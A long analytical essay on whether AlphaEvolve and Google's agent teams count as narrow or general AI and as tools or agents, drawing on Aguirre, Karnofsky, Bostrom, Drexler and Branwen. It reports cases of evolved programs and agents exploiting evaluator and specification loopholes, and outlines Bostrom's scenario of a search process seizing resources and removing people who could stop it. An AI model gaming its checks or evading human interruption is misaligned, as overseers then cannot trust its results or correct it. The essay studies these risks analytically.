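Many published definitions combine two or more of these meanings. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks, that needs retraining for new ones, and has a narrow scope. This definition covers both construction and competence. AlphaFold meets every part of it. AlphaEvolve has a limited scope, but it moves from sphere arrangements to job scheduling without retraining.

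A system's narrowness in construction depends on the range of abilities its training produces, even if the training has a single objective. Developers train language models largely on one task, predicting text, and some people have called them narrow AI for that reason. Aguirre considers this misleading, because predicting text well requires many different abilities.

### Degrees of breadth

A system can be far better than any human and still be narrow. In 2024, Morris and colleagues proposed a widely cited classification that rates breadth and performance separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that this classification places AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at the "virtuoso" level, which requires top 1% human skill, and still counts it as narrow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise does not count AlphaFold or AlphaGo as superintelligent, because each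 is superhuman in only one domain. By the same reasoning, AlphaEvolve's record for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices is evidence of its skill but not of its breadth.

Breadth also comes in degrees. *AI as IA* (2025) treats both Deep Blue and AlphaZero as narrow, but points out that Deep Blue was narrower, since it played only chess while AlphaZero also mastered Go and shogi. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category to Morris and colleagues' scheme, between narrow and general:

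| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Narrow | A clearly scoped task or set of tasks |
| Broad | A diverse and complex set of tasks across several domains |
| General | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |

"Broad" describes AlphaEvolve's competence better than "narrow" or "general" does. Its successes range from chip circuits to geometry, but a user cannot ask it to summarize a contract or plan a trip.

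### How other writers classify the systems

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) found the range of problems that the system could address "remarkably narrow", even compared with other AI systems for mathematics. *Nature* had called it a "general-purpose science AI" in a headline, and Davis replied that "general-purpose" was "the exact opposite of the truth". Davis also saw no evidence that AlphaEvolve would be useful in science outside mathematics.

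Davis's doubt about other sciences has not held up well. A year later, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made the software company Schrödinger's molecular simulations about four times as fast and improved the logistics company FM Logistic's routing by 10.4%. It also reported that AlphaEvolve had raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution to an electricity grid problem from 14% to over 88%. In each case, though, AlphaEvolve was improving something that a computer could score. Davis underestimated how many fields have such problems, but was right that AlphaEvolve handles only this kind.

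Kohli, DeepMind's head of science, agrees with Davis that AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator but disagrees that this limits it to few problems. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, he called AlphaEvolve "extremely general" in the kinds of code it can search, from Python to Verilog, a language for describing chips. He said its only requirement is an evaluator that can quickly judge each proposal.

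Whether a writer calls AlphaEvolve general or narrow depends largely on what they compare it with. Google DeepMind's white paper compares it with AlphaTensor and says that AlphaEvolve did better "despite being general-purpose". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls it a "generic" coding agent, then compares it with the whole of mathematics and cautions that it is "not a general-purpose solver". The same study describes AlphaEvolve, Deep Think and AlphaProof together as specialized AI systems. Google Cloud compares AlphaEvolve with assistants that write software from a plain description.

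Bäuerle and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve to an electron microscope because experts operate it closely and adjust it as they go. The comparison also helps with the question of breadth. An electron microscope does one thing, producing images of very small structures, but biologists, geologists and chip engineers all use it. Whether it seems narrow or general-purpose depends on whether one counts its functions or the fields that use it. AlphaEvolve similarly does one thing, improving programs that can be scored, in many fields.

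The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery* that FunSearch's language model worked in a "very narrow, prescribed way" inside a larger system, and that mathematicians had to write new code for each problem. This describes narrowness in task and access well, but it doesn't address what the same model could do elsewhere.

In *The new AI for science is different*, the climate scientist Thomas DeWitt puts AlphaEvolve and narrow scientific AI in separate categories. To solve a differential equation with AI, climate scientists usually train a neural network on many examples of starting conditions and results, and the network then predicts the result directly. DeWitt compares this to a person guessing from experience. A language model can instead write an algorithm that solves the equation, and people can read the algorithm, test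 it and perhaps prove it correct. DeWitt concludes that people are mistaken to judge systems like AlphaEvolve by the limits of the older kind of AI.

This difference is real, but it mostly concerns what a system produces. A model trained only on code would also write algorithms, so DeWitt's distinction would put it in the same category as AlphaEvolve even if it could do nothing else.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists AlphaEvolve as general-purpose AI, alongside ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. It defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specializing in one function or domain. More surprisingly, the list includes AlphaFold 3. Kohli explains that this version predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and other molecules, as well as the shapes of single proteins. The safety report includes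 models of this type because people can adapt them to further tasks, such as designing small ring-shaped proteins.

Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow, while the safety report classifies AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. These classifications are closer than they look. Aguirre treats the need to retrain a system for new tasks as a sign of narrowness, the safety report treats the possibility of adapting it as a sign of generality, and many systems have both properties. But if AlphaFold 3 counts as general-purpose, the term no longer distinguishes AlphaFold from AlphaEvolve, and a policy restricting general-purpose AI would also restrict the standard example of safe narrow AI.

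*Quo Vadis?* sorts scientific AI by the role it plays in research. Its "specialized" category covers any system optimized for a narrowly defined scientific task, whatever its architecture. A system can therefore count as specialized even if it contains a general model.

### The argument that AlphaEvolve is not narrow

Someone who thinks that the general model does disqualify it could argue as follows:

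1. AlphaEvolve needs a general model.
2. Whatever needs a general model contains general abilities.
3. Whatever contains general abilities is not narrow.
4. Therefore, AlphaEvolve is not narrow.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Whether AlphaEvolve needs a general model depends on the problem. FunSearch set its records with a code model, and a small open model later beat AlphaEvolve's first result on packing circles. But a weaker model is not necessarily a narrower one. Aguirre gives a small language model as an example of AI that is general but not very capable. A fair test would use a model that programs as well as Gemini but can do little else, and Google DeepMind's ablations did not include such a model.

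Such a model might be hard to build. A model has to understand much more than programming languages to make good use of the advice and research papers in AlphaEvolve's prompts. A narrower model is more plausible for a single family of problems with a good skeleton.

AlphaEvolve contains a general model. Whether it needs one matters mainly to people who want to build a narrower replacement.

AlphaEvolve both needs a general model and contains general abilities, because it calls Gemini in every cycle. Some of its products needed a general model to be discovered but don't contain general abilities themselves. For example, Google used a language model to find its data-center scheduling rule, but the rule is a four-term formula with no model inside.

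Someone who considers AlphaEvolve narrow might reply that it is only the search loop, and that Gemini is a separate service. The white paper partly supports this by describing AlphaEvolve as "model-agnostic", meaning that it can run on different language models. But the loop cannot propose edits without a model, so on its own it has almost no competence to classify.

The most disputed premise is that a system cannot be narrow if any part of it has general abilities. A pocket calculator seems to be a counterexample. Many calculators contain a general-purpose processor, which could run any program that fits in its memory, but they still only do arithmetic. Morris and colleagues use calculator software as an example of a narrow system.

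However, a processor has no competence of its own, though it could be part of a general system. To make a calculator's chip translate a letter, a person would first have to write a translation program, which is nearly all of the work. Gemini is already a general system, so a person who took it out of AlphaEvolve could have it translate the letter immediately.

A better counterexample involves abilities that are present but never used. Morris and colleagues classify Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, as general because its workers can do so many things. Suppose a company uses the site only to have workers mark which photographs show a cat, and sells the results. The workers can still cook, argue and write poems, but the company's customers can buy only cat labels. It is natural to call the workers general and the labeling service narrow.

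But this restriction applies only to some people. Anyone who has the model can run it outside the search loop and use its other abilities. Someone who runs OpenEvolve with a downloaded model can stop the search and ask the same model about chemistry, and Google can do the same with Gemini. A Google Cloud customer cannot do this through AlphaEvolve but can get Gemini from Google in other ways, so AlphaEvolve's restrictions don't keep the model's general abilities from its customers.

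AlphaFold is different in this respect. Without the software around it, AlphaFold's network still predicts molecular structures, and turning it into a chatbot would mean training a new model.

The argument therefore shows that AlphaEvolve is not narrow in construction, which is nearly true by definition. It does not show that the system is broad in task or access, since a general model can work on one objective behind a restrictive interface. It also does not settle whether the system is narrow in competence, because Gemini can do many things that the complete system does not offer.

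### The argument from limited inputs and outputs

The opposite argument ignores the model and looks at what goes into the system and what comes out:

1. AlphaEvolve accepts only a working program, an evaluator and instructions for improving the program, and it returns only programs and their scores.
2. A system with such limited inputs and outputs can do only a small range of things.
3. Whatever can do only a small range of things is narrow.
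4. Therefore, AlphaEvolve is narrow.

Google Cloud's documentation supports the description of the inputs and outputs. AlphaEvolve does not turn a plain description or unfinished code into working software, and Google Cloud advises against using it just to tidy up code. AlphaEvolve is also unsuitable for some standard optimization problems, such as linear programming, where existing methods give exact answers and would probably do better.

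The argument's weak point is its assumption that a system with limited inputs and outputs must have a small range of abilities. This is true of AlphaFold, which takes descriptions of molecules and returns their shapes, so nobody can use it to schedule jobs. But FunSearch and AlphaEvolve output programs, which can express any calculation that a computer can carry out. A text-only chatbot is the least narrow system in the table, even though it accepts and returns only text.

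AlphaEvolve's outputs do not have to be programs in the ordinary sense. For the tests of safety filters, it evolved English instructions, and another language model scored the results. The same method could in principle improve a business letter or a speech, to the extent that a language model can grade them.

The argument works better for FunSearch. Whatever code the model writes for the cap set problem, the skeleton only uses it to build a set of points. But this limit applies only to that problem, and another user can write a skeleton for bin packing and run the same system on it. FunSearch's skeletons therefore make each run very narrow without making the system equally narrow.

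AlphaEvolve can relax this limit even within a run, because an evolved search program can use almost any method that finishes in the time allowed.

The need for a score restricts AlphaEvolve most, and this limit is partly practical. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that people could serve as evaluators if they could judge enough programs accurately, although the team had not tried this.

The range of problems AlphaEvolve can solve also changes with the model inside it. A better Gemini can let it solve new problems while the inputs and outputs stay the same. AlphaFold's abilities stay the same until somebody trains a new version.

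The remaining premise, that a system with a small range is narrow, is true by definition if "narrow" refers to competence. But people often value narrow AI for its predictability, which a small range does not guarantee. Aguirre gives a second definition based on predictability, in which narrow AI resembles ordinary software because its results can surprise people but its scope and behavior do not. A chess program may play a move that no human expected, but it will only play chess.

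AlphaFold fits this definition well, but AlphaEvolve fits it only in part. Its user knows that a run will end with a program and a score, but not what the candidate programs will do during the run. One candidate redefined what "length" meant for a list, and some early runs on disguised requests crashed the servers they were using. Limits on the form of the output did not prevent either problem.

### Aguirre's three axes

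According to Aguirre, the danger of advanced AI comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Narrowness is therefore only one of several ways to avoid the danger. Aguirre argues that people should not build systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts. So far, only humans have combined them at a high level.

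In the chapter on alternatives on the Keep The Future Human website, Aguirre gives examples of systems with just one of the properties. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Aguirre considers these the least problematic kinds of AI. He says systems with two of the properties are more widely useful but riskier, and will take "major efforts to manage".

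Aguirre published the essay ten weeks before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, so it does not classify that system. Applying Aguirre's definitions gives roughly these positions:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Very high in one domain |
| AlphaTensor | Low | Low | High in one domain |
| FunSearch with a code model | Low | Low to medium | Modest for the model, high for the best results |
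| AlphaEvolve with Gemini | Low to medium | Medium; high for Gemini alone | High on problems with a score |
| General chatbot asked one mathematics question | Low | High | High with the best current models |

AlphaEvolve's autonomy is open to dispute, because it can test thousands of programs without supervision but the user sets the goal and decides what to do with the result. The other positions are also approximate, and Aguirre describes the categories as points on continuous scales. Aguirre's own examples are debatable too. The essay lists MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess, shogi and video games, as general-purpose AI, but DeepMind trained a separate, narrow network for each game, so only the training method was general.

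AlphaEvolve has a good deal of two of these properties and less of the third. That puts it among the systems that Aguirre would allow with careful management, along with a chatbot that uses the same model. AlphaEvolve is less general than the chatbot because it accepts only tasks with a score, but somewhat more autonomous because it works longer without a person.

Under this account, a system can be acceptable without being narrow. Aguirre's preferred alternative, Tool AI, can combine narrow systems with general-purpose AI at about the level of an average person, if people have guaranteed control over the whole. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of a failure and a good reason to believe that number. AlphaEvolve's evaluator scores each program, but the score does not estimate how likely the system is to do something harmful.

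Whether AlphaEvolve meets Aguirre's conditions also depends on which model it uses. Aguirre gave OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as examples of general-purpose AI at the average human level. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the same search loop could meet the conditions with one model and fail them with a later one.

Aguirre suggests building systems from several AI and ordinary software parts, so that people can monitor how the parts work together. In that design, no single part comes close to human-level general AI, and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. AlphaEvolve has the reverse structure, since its most general part is Gemini and the loop around it offers users only some of what Gemini can do. Removing the controls around Gemini would leave a general model with all its abilities, whereas each part of Aguirre's system would still be limited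 if its controls broke down.

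## Tool or agent

Whether a system is narrow depends on how much it can do, but whether it is a tool or an agent depends on who sets the goals and who acts. A tool does what a person asks and leaves that person to set the goals and act in the world, whereas an agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

A general system can therefore be a tool, like a chatbot that only answers questions, and a narrow system can be an agent, like a program that trades one kind of bond on its own. Borg, Google's data-center scheduler, is a modest example of a narrow agent because it assigns jobs to machines without an engineer approving each placement.

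### Karnofsky's two steps

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the distinction between tools and agents into the debate about AI risk. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) reviewed an organization that studied the dangers of superintelligent agents, and objected that it had neglected a safer design. The main example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than most people can but only displays them, so the driver can follow or ignore them.

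Karnofsky described both designs as short procedures with the same first step. In paraphrase:

```
Both:   1. Work out which action would maximize P, given the data.
Tool:   2. Show the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
Agent:  2. Carry out that action.
```

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose the tool version of the second. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software already worked this way. The tool version contains no instruction to bring P about, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

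AlphaEvolve mostly passes this test, because the user sets the objective and the length of the run, and people decide whether to use the code it returns.

But unlike a route, which is one recommendation, a program is a rule for many actions. When Google's engineers approved the Borg formula, they approved in advance every placement it would influence. They could do this responsibly because they could work out what its four terms would do. Karnofsky's tool also explains the likely effects of its advice, whereas an AlphaEvolve user who receives hundreds of lines of code has to work out the effects for themselves.

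Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve an agent. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* uses the word for both AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist, a system that proposes scientific hypotheses. The abstract of *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls AlphaEvolve both a "coding agent" and a "tool."

The word "agent" fits AlphaEvolve during a run, when it selects, changes and executes thousands of programs without human approval, but the system does not act on its results outside the run.

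### Bostrom's reply: the danger of powerful search

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom answered the tool proposal by arguing that a powerful enough search could cause harm even if nobody had designed it as an agent. In traditional programming, people have to understand a task well enough to write out the solution, whereas in a search they only specify what counts as success, and the computer finds a solution they may never have considered.

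One danger is that the result may meet the formal criterion in a way nobody intended. Bostrom illustrated this with an experiment in evolutionary search, in which researchers had a computer evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a capacitor, which seemed indispensable. The winning circuit looked as though it should not work. It used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which it then amplified.

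The same mechanism operates when AlphaEvolve's programs exploit flaws in an evaluator. The harm an unforeseen solution can do depends on what the search returns and how strictly someone checks it.

An extreme case comes from Antigravity, Google's programming environment. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026), a German report on a Google announcement, describes how a team of AI agents rewrote most of Zircon in the programming language Rust. Zircon is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls a computer's memory and hardware. In two weeks, the agents produced about 800,000 lines of code that passed all the kernel's unit tests and started up on real hardware.

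| What the search returns | Check | What an unforeseen solution could do |
|---|---|---|
| 512 vectors | Exact | No harm, since any set that passes is a cap set |
| Borg's four-term formula | Simulator, then measurements in operation | Waste computing capacity |
| Faster code for part of a language model | Timing, random inputs and expert review | Give wrong results on rare inputs |
| 800,000 lines of a kernel | Unit tests and a successful start | Anything a kernel can do that the tests miss |

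Bostrom's worry about results hardly applies to cap sets or matrix multiplication algorithms, because an exact check leaves little room for a harmful surprise.

The worry grows as programs get longer and scores get looser. A second Antigravity project shows how a criterion can omit something the user wants. Agents rewrote a video decoder in about 170,000 lines of Rust, and the new version's output matched the original's bit for bit. According to KIberblick, the first version was four times slower than the original. After the agents were given a speed target and tools to measure speed, they made their version 20% to 30% faster than the original. A security hole might be harder to notice than slowness.

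Bostrom also saw a danger in the search process itself. A sophisticated search process might plan its own work, including what data to collect and how to use its computing resources. If it were superintelligent, its plan might start with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it.

This has little opportunity to happen in AlphaEvolve, because ordinary code manages the search and the language model never plans a whole run. In search mode, the evolved programs also run searches, but each looks for one kind of mathematical object and stops after a fixed time. Bostrom's extreme example also assumes a far more capable system. The concern becomes more relevant when language models start to manage the search.

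### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single agent. Drexler expected it to develop as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited resources and time. Some services would develop new ones. The collection could then do almost anything, including improve itself, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

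Drexler gave translation as one example. A good translator needs to know a great deal about the world, and an AI translator could become better than any human, but its task would still end when it delivered the text. A general model can therefore serve as a tool, because a system can have broad knowledge without broad aims.

AlphaEvolve closely matches this picture. Each run has a task, a budget and an end, and the product may be a component of another system. AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of Gemini, the model it uses, and people decided to adopt the improvement. Drexler had this kind of human-directed AI development in mind.

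Drexler's account does not remove Bostrom's worry about results. A service that finds programs by search can deliver a harmful one while staying within its limits on time and resources. The people who set up the task also choose its limits, and they can choose loose ones. Drexler proposed having separate systems check each other's work, which helps only if the checker doesn't share the fault of the system it checks.

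### Branwen's two pressures

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools even if tools were safer. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for pressure on the people who build and buy AI.

Part of the argument is that companies gain an advantage by removing the person who approves each step, because a system that waits for approval is slower and more expensive than one that acts without it.

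Branwen also argued that agents would be better at thinking. Choosing which data to examine, which experiment to run or how long to work on a problem is an action. A system that makes these choices well should reach better answers than one that has to work with whatever it receives. If so, a company could want an agent even for a purely intellectual task, such as finding a better bin-packing rule.

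Karnofsky's proposal works only if developers can separate working out an answer from acting on it. Branwen argues that a system needs to act to work out the best answer. But running an experiment in a sandbox is one kind of action, and a developer can allow it without letting the system act in the world.

### Giving the model control of the search

Systems descended from AlphaEvolve differ in how many of these choices they leave to the language model. In AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, the model usually answers one request at a time. Peng and colleagues contrast this with CORAL, in which persistent agents can inspect every earlier attempt and choose which to build on. ReASearch goes further and has no external search controller, so a single agent decides what to evaluate.

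AgenticEvolve, designed by Peng and colleagues, lies between these. Its agents can run up to ten experiments before each submission and can ignore programs that arrive from other islands. Fixed code scores and stores the submissions, and ends the run after 30 per island. The system hides the evaluator's tests from the agents. It also withholds whatever a program prints during evaluation, since a program could print information about the tests. However, these limits are rules in the software around the agent, and no operating-system sandbox enforces them.

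Branwen's claim about thinking has held up well in this work. AgenticEvolve found better programs when its agents could experiment. Peng and colleagues cite similar results from other groups. ReASearch's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, fell by a third when it couldn't run Python code. With one language model, SR-Scientist, an agent that looks for scientific equations, closely fitted 63.6% of its problems when it had a data-analysis tool and 35.7% when it didn't. The loss was smaller with two other models.

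A search loop can also produce programs that themselves call language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports trying this on two artificial problems. In one, the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could use part of its budget to question a language model.

A program of this kind is much less predictable than the Borg formula. Its behavior depends on the model's replies and can change when somebody updates the model, even if the code stays the same. This is harmless in a guessing game, but if a company gave such a program access to its email or servers, a search that had worked as a tool would have produced an agent. The person who approved the program would be approving choices that are not written in the code.

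### Google's agent teams

In May 2026, Google (2026) reported that agents in Antigravity had built an operating system that could run the game FreeDoom. Google distinguished step-by-step work with agents from "fire-and-forget" work, in which a person sets a task and comes back later. By August, Google (2026) had described Teamwork, an Antigravity framework in which teams of agents collaborate and criticize each other's work for hours or days. The teams had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, with computer-checked proofs of more than 40 pages.

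Automatic checkers test whether the agents' attempts work. KIberblick reports that Google calls them "falsifiers", and that they include test suites, simulators, the proof checker Lean and hardware measurements. Software rewrites such as Zircon must pass the original tests, which the agents cannot edit.

Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, give the fullest account of how Google's agent teams can work. They wanted quantum computer programs that need fewer resources. Existing quantum computers are far too small to run most of these programs, and ordinary computers cannot simulate them, so an evaluator could not test each candidate by running it.

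The researchers instead wrote a specification in Lean for each problem. It stated what the program had to do and how to calculate its cost, and left gaps for the program and the proofs. They started several teams of Gemini 4 agents with general instructions to reduce the cost, and did not steer them during the runs. Each researcher chose how to organize a team, and the agents could use simulations, numerical optimization and remote computers.

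The teams shared verified programs, partial results and dead ends on a wiki, and met every four hours in an online forum to criticize proposals. The best programs reduced the resources needed for a fusion simulation by a factor of 11.8, a photochemistry simulation by 8.2 and a drug-metabolism calculation by 2.5. These resources are measured as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are especially demanding operations.

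Exchanges between teams contributed to the improvements. In the photochemistry problem, the lead changed teams eight times after the first team's initial run. The largest single improvement, a 34% cut, began as one team's forum proposal, which another team refined and proved. Averaged over the three simulations, 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from the forum and 15% from the wiki and shared code, counting from when both channels were in use.

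These systems are agents in a much fuller sense than AlphaEvolve. They choose their methods, divide up the work and decide which ideas to pursue, so Bostrom's concern about searches that plan themselves applies more directly to them. A related problem was that Shirobokov and colleagues' agents could change files in their workspace, so they might have weakened a theorem or added a convenient assumption to make a proof go through. A separate verifier therefore checked every submission against a frozen copy of the specification.

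The verifier could not correct a bad specification. Some candidates lowered their official cost by exploiting how the specification counted one type of gate, without improving the program. The researchers and the teams had to revise the specification to close such loopholes.

By Karnofsky's test, the whole arrangement is still a tool for quantum computing, because it returns proved programs to people, who decide what to do with them. The three simulation programs need quantum computers far larger than any that exist, so nobody can run them yet.

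### Do the teams replace AlphaEvolve?

Shirobokov and colleagues contrast their approach with systems built around a "single search loop", and cite AlphaEvolve as an example. As they describe it, their agents do not run AlphaEvolve as a component.

However, much of the loop remains in another form. The wiki stores the best verified program for each problem, and new teams can start from it. By default, a new program replaces the stored one only if it passes the verifier and lowers the cost by at least 5%. The cycle of proposing, scoring, storing and selecting is the same, but there is no longer a fixed procedure for choosing parents and requesting one edit at a time.

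Fast scoring also remained valuable. In a task to compute the arcsine function, the agents could begin with a restricted class of programs that an ordinary computer can check in seconds. Searching this class reduced the cost from more than 108 million to 415,000. The agents then used formal proofs to search a wider class, which reduced the cost by another 11%.

Other systems combine loops and agents differently. AgenticEvolve puts agents inside a fixed evolutionary loop. Co-Scientist is a group of agents that includes an "evolution agent", which refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses (Google DeepMind, 2026). Co-Scientist ranks these hypotheses through comparisons and simulated debates, which are a much weaker check than an exact evaluator.

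Agent teams have adopted the loop's basic principle and extended it to problems that are hard to score by running a program, but the simpler loop is still in use. Google still sells AlphaEvolve alongside Co-Scientist. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (October 2026), Gu, Kemeny and colleagues used an evolutionary search with an independent evaluator to design circuits for eight tasks. In seven of them, the search significantly reduced both the number of qubits and the number of resource-intensive gates.

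### Branwen's prediction so far

The history of these systems supports Branwen in one respect. Developers gave the model more choices at each stage, and the experiments with and without tools suggest that this often improved the results. FunSearch's model continued a list of functions, and less than three years later Google was offering teams of agents that plan their own work for days. Over the same period, human approval of individual steps largely disappeared.

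People still choose the problems, write or approve the tests, and decide whether to use the output. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* stresses that all of its recent results came from collaboration with human experts. Such collaboration can involve little supervision during a run. In the quantum project, the researchers reviewed the specification beforehand and then relied on the verifier.

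Competition does not always favor the more agentic design either. Google, for example, chose a readable formula over reinforcement learning for Borg. KIberblick also reports that Google found sequential writing and revising worked better than parallel agents on code with closely interdependent parts. That result is more about the number of agents than their independence, but it is a reason not to assume that adding agents always helps.

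So far, the evidence supports Branwen's claim about thinking more than the claim about acting. It is of little use for judging the claim about acting, because waiting for a person to approve the final result does relatively little harm in research. Companies have more to gain from removing that approval where delays do more harm, as in trading or the defense of computer networks.

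## Whether such systems could be kept if superintelligence were given up

Advocates of giving up superintelligence point to narrow scientific systems as evidence that people would keep many of the benefits of AI. AlphaEvolve's record supports them only if three claims are true:

1. A general model well short of superintelligence, held at a fixed level, is enough for valuable discoveries.
2. The search loop does not itself push AI towards superintelligence.
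3. A rule can permit systems like AlphaEvolve and still forbid superintelligence.

If a search using a fixed language model soon ran out of useful things to find, there would be little worth keeping. If the search loop speeds up AI development, keeping it would weaken the ban on superintelligence. If nobody can write a workable rule that separates such systems from superintelligence, governments would have to give up both or neither.

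### What a model at a fixed level can find

Every AlphaEvolve result so far came from a model well short of superintelligence. Google's data-center scheduling rule was in production before Gemini 2.0 came out, and Gemini 2.0 was enough to find the 48-multiplication algorithm. Google DeepMind's May 2026 report gives the widest range of results. All the figures in the table come from the company.

| Field | What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported result |
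|---|---|---|
| Genomics | A neural network that corrects DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Power grids | A neural network that plans the flow of electricity | Workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Natural disasters | Models that predict the risk of fires, floods and 18 other hazards | 5% higher accuracy |
| Quantum computing | Circuits for simulating molecules | Errors ten times lower than with conventional methods |
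| Databases | The rule by which Google's Spanner merges stored data | 20% less data written to storage per request |
| Software | The translation of code into machine instructions | Programs take up almost 9% less storage |
| Computer memory | Rules for what to delete from a cache | Two days of work instead of months |

*Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* lists no failures or costs, and some of the benefits it describes have yet to be realized. Kohli and Vahdat describe the grid result as a potential shown in simulations. A director at PacBio, which makes DNA sequencing machines, expects the better accuracy to help researchers but says only that it "might" reveal unknown disease-causing mutations.

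*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a single use in much more detail. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, a hospital could have a cloud company analyze patient records without letting the company read them. But such calculations need 100 to 100,000 times as much computing and memory as ordinary ones.

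AlphaEvolve started from code that experts had already optimized for Google's AI chips, and in 24 hours it cut the time for one central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. It made the code reuse data that the old version had loaded repeatedly, and it split a large array in two so that the chip could load one half while working on the other. The biggest speedup came from deleting an unnecessary conversion between number formats. A person still reviews the best program before it goes into the software library, because nobody has a reliable automatic way to check that the new code always does the same thing as the old.

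Engineers know all of these techniques, and a model held at its present level could keep finding such improvements as long as people bring it new programs, chips and evaluators. Its results could also improve as computing gets cheaper and users learn to set up their problems better.

The strength of the model would still limit what these systems could find, since stronger models find constructions that weaker ones miss. Gains on a single problem can run out quickly, as they have for packing 26 circles into a square. Nobody has run such a system with the same model for years to see how quickly it stops producing useful results across many problems.

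The claim is therefore well supported for engineering and mathematical constructions, where a computer can score the answer. It is much weaker for medicine. AlphaEvolve can improve the software that reads a patient's DNA, but it cannot replace the laboratory and clinical tests a new drug needs.

### Using the loop to improve AI

From the beginning, Google has used AlphaEvolve to improve AI. Three of the four engineering projects in the 2025 white paper concerned the programs and chips that run AI models.

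One search produced the rule for dividing up matrix multiplications, which made them 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures suggest that the affected multiplications took up only about 5% of the training time. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed months. Another search produced the 32% faster version of FlashAttention and made the steps before and after that calculation 15% faster.

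The third project, the simplified circuit for Google's AI chips, mattered less than it may sound, because other design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage. But a year later, according to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of chips. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said it had proposed a "counterintuitive" circuit that went directly into the new design. Customers also use AlphaEvolve on AI. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

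The loop could also improve models by supplying training data. A model in a search loop finds better answers than it would give on its own. Developers could train the next model to produce answers of that quality directly, put the new model in the loop, and repeat. The white paper calls this a "natural next step", and ThetaEvolve already does something like it on a small scale. AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way, by training its network on the results of its own searches.

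In 2025, Google DeepMind described the gains from AlphaEvolve's work on its own infrastructure and models as "moderate", and said that each round of feedback took months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals three or four days of ordinary progress. The comparison is loose, because faster code can save time without reducing the number of operations.

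Google's statements from late 2026 about automating AI research are mixed. The table of contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, lists the findings that AI research shows "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the model's unusually high score on its internal index to more computing power and organizational investment.

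The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he did not claim that the process ran on its own, and stressed that people would continue to oversee it.

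Both accounts could be true. If each advance is harder than the last, AI could be doing a large share of the work while overall progress stays at its old pace. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting the company's products. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal assessment of this question. Neither account separates AlphaEvolve's contribution from that of the coding assistants and other AI tools Google's researchers use, so its share is unknown.

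Google's use of the loop does advance AI, though perhaps not by much. The loop can also be used for tasks that improve no AI model, such as searching for sphere arrangements. Advocates could make a weaker claim, that the loop does not advance AI as long as people keep it away from AI development. But that requires a rule about which tasks are allowed, and some tasks serve several purposes. Faster matrix multiplication helps both scientific simulations and language models. The scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources was not an AI project, but Google can use the recovered capacity to train AI.

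### What the EU's AI Act would cover

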